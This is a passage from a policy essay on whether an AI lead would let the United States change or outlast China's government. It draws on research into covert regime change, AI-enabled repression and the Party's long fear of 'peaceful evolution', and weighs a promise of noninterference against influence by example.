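An intelligence service could try to change a rival's government faster. Lindsey O'Rourke counted 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War. About 39 percent of them installed the government Washington wanted, and most of the successes were against weak states. In the early 1950s, the CIA and British intelligence sent agents into Albania to start a revolt, and the communist government caught most of them. The CIA also tried to build a resistance inside China. In 1952,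 China captured a CIA officer, John Downey, in Manchuria and held him in prison for 20 years. According to a 2017 report in *The New York Times*, China killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012.

Better AI could help spies find dissatisfied officials, forge convincing documents or read the Politburo's messages. This could improve the odds of removing a government, but would do less to determine what came next. Alexander Downes's record of foreign-imposed regime change, the fullest compiled, lists 120 leaders removed between 1816 and 2011. He finds that such removals make civil war more likely and do not reduce the chance of conflict between the intervening state and its target. He finds a similar pattern after allowing for the possibility that interveners choose countries that were already unstable.

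Downes and Jonathan Monten also examined 70 imposed changes of government from the twentieth century and found that, on average, they did not bring democracy. Interveners that sponsored elections and new institutions succeeded mainly in countries that were already fairly rich, had few ethnic divisions and had some experience of representative government. West Germany and Japan, the successes that advocates usually cite, met these conditions, and the United States had occupied both.

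China meets some of the conditions, because it is richer than most of the countries in these studies and more than 90 percent of its people are Han Chinese. But it has almost no experience of national democracy, and nobody proposes to occupy it. It also has nuclear weapons, which Libya did not have when its government fell. Even a modest chance of civil war is much more dangerous when the winners, the losers or a frightened general might control such weapons.

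### AI that keeps governments in power

AI may also make a weaker rival's government last longer. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared Chinese police purchases of facial-recognition AI with records of local protests. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. To test whether it reduced protests, they looked at days when the weather made protests more likely, and found fewer protests in places that had already bought more of it.

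In a cross-country study, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright found that 37 of 91 dictatorships collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors used significantly more digital repression. But the survivors may have been stronger for other reasons, such as money or loyal police, that also helped them get better surveillance. The Chinese study is better evidence of cause and effect, but it concerns cameras and software far simpler than today's AI.

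Amodei expects AI to help dictators repress their people more than it does now. At present a dictator needs people to carry out his orders, and they sometimes refuse. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and other commanders took his place. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup failed within three days. A dictator with armed drones would not have to rely on soldiers who might refuse. Amodei worries that even if several powers had strong AI and none could defeat the others, each might repress its own people in a way that those people could never overturn.

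A lead in AI would do little to stop a rival government from using AI to repress its own citizens. A government trying to identify protesters needs only a model good enough to use against people who have nothing comparable. China could be two years behind the United States and still far ahead of anyone in Sichuan who wanted to organise a strike. Anthropic warns that the best models would allow "automated repression at scale", but models a generation older might allow it too.

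Anyone who shares Amodei's fears has less reason to wait. Kennan could recommend patience because he thought time was working against the Soviet system. If AI makes autocracy permanent, a leading state that wants political change in China would have to deny China powerful AI or bring down its government before repression is automated. A strategy meant to be peaceful would then come to rely on threats and sabotage. The Party's machines could also be a weakness, since a state with better hacking tools might be able to switch them off, but Chinese leaders would know that and would have another reason to catch up.

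### Peaceful evolution and the promise not to interfere

Since the 1950s, China's leaders have expected the West to try to change their government. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, said in 1957 that communist rule in China was "a passing and not a perpetual phase", and spoke of bringing change by peaceful means. In November 1959 Mao had several of Dulles's speeches translated and given to senior officials, with his own comments on the danger of "peaceful evolution". After the protests of 1989, Deng Xiaoping said that the West was fighting a world war without gun smoke to turn socialist countries capitalist. In 2013 a secret Party directive, Document No. 9, listed constitutional democracy, "universal values", civil society and Western ideas of journalism among the dangers officials had to resist.

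A Chinese official with this history in mind would find it hard to believe Aschenbrenner's pledge of noninterference if other influential Americans were promising to unblock information and weaken autocracies from within. The benefits could be the means of interference, since an American AI that diagnosed illnesses in Chinese clinics could also answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

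Suppose the Party's leaders would lose 10 by accepting a deal that leaves China second in AI, would lose another 100 if they fell from power, and expect to lose 30 if they refuse. If they see a 5 percent chance that accepting will lead to their fall, their expected loss from accepting is 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15, so they accept. At 40 percent it is 50, so they refuse. The threshold is 20 percent, and American talk of an "eternal 1991" could raise their estimate above that even if no American agency acted on it. The leaders would make this decision, though most of China's people might gain from the deal.

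Defenders of the long view can answer that a country can influence a rival by example and attraction without interfering in its affairs. Kennan thought the outcome would depend largely on whether Americans lived up to their "own best traditions", and a country can govern itself well without breaking a promise to another. Washington could give up covert operations, funding for opposition groups and attacks on Chinese censorship, while Americans kept publishing what they liked. It could also welcome Chinese tourists and students, as Weiss and Steinberg suggest. The number of Chinese students at American universities has fallen from about 370,000 in 2019–20 to about 266,000 in 2024–25.

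This would not completely reassure the Party, because Document No. 9 treats the ideas themselves as a danger. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 largely because so many of its citizens preferred the West. But China's leaders lived with the appeal of American life through decades of trade, and they can respond to it with better government as well as censorship. They could also check whether Washington had stopped doing at least some of the things it had renounced.

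A leading state that relies on attraction has to accept that it may not work. China might keep its present government for another century, and the United States would still have to keep its promise. The United States would also have to be attractive, and more computing power would not obviously make it so. In the 2025 Democracy Perception Index, a survey covering about 100 countries, negative views of the United States exceeded positive ones by 5 percentage points, while positive views of China exceeded negative ones by 14.
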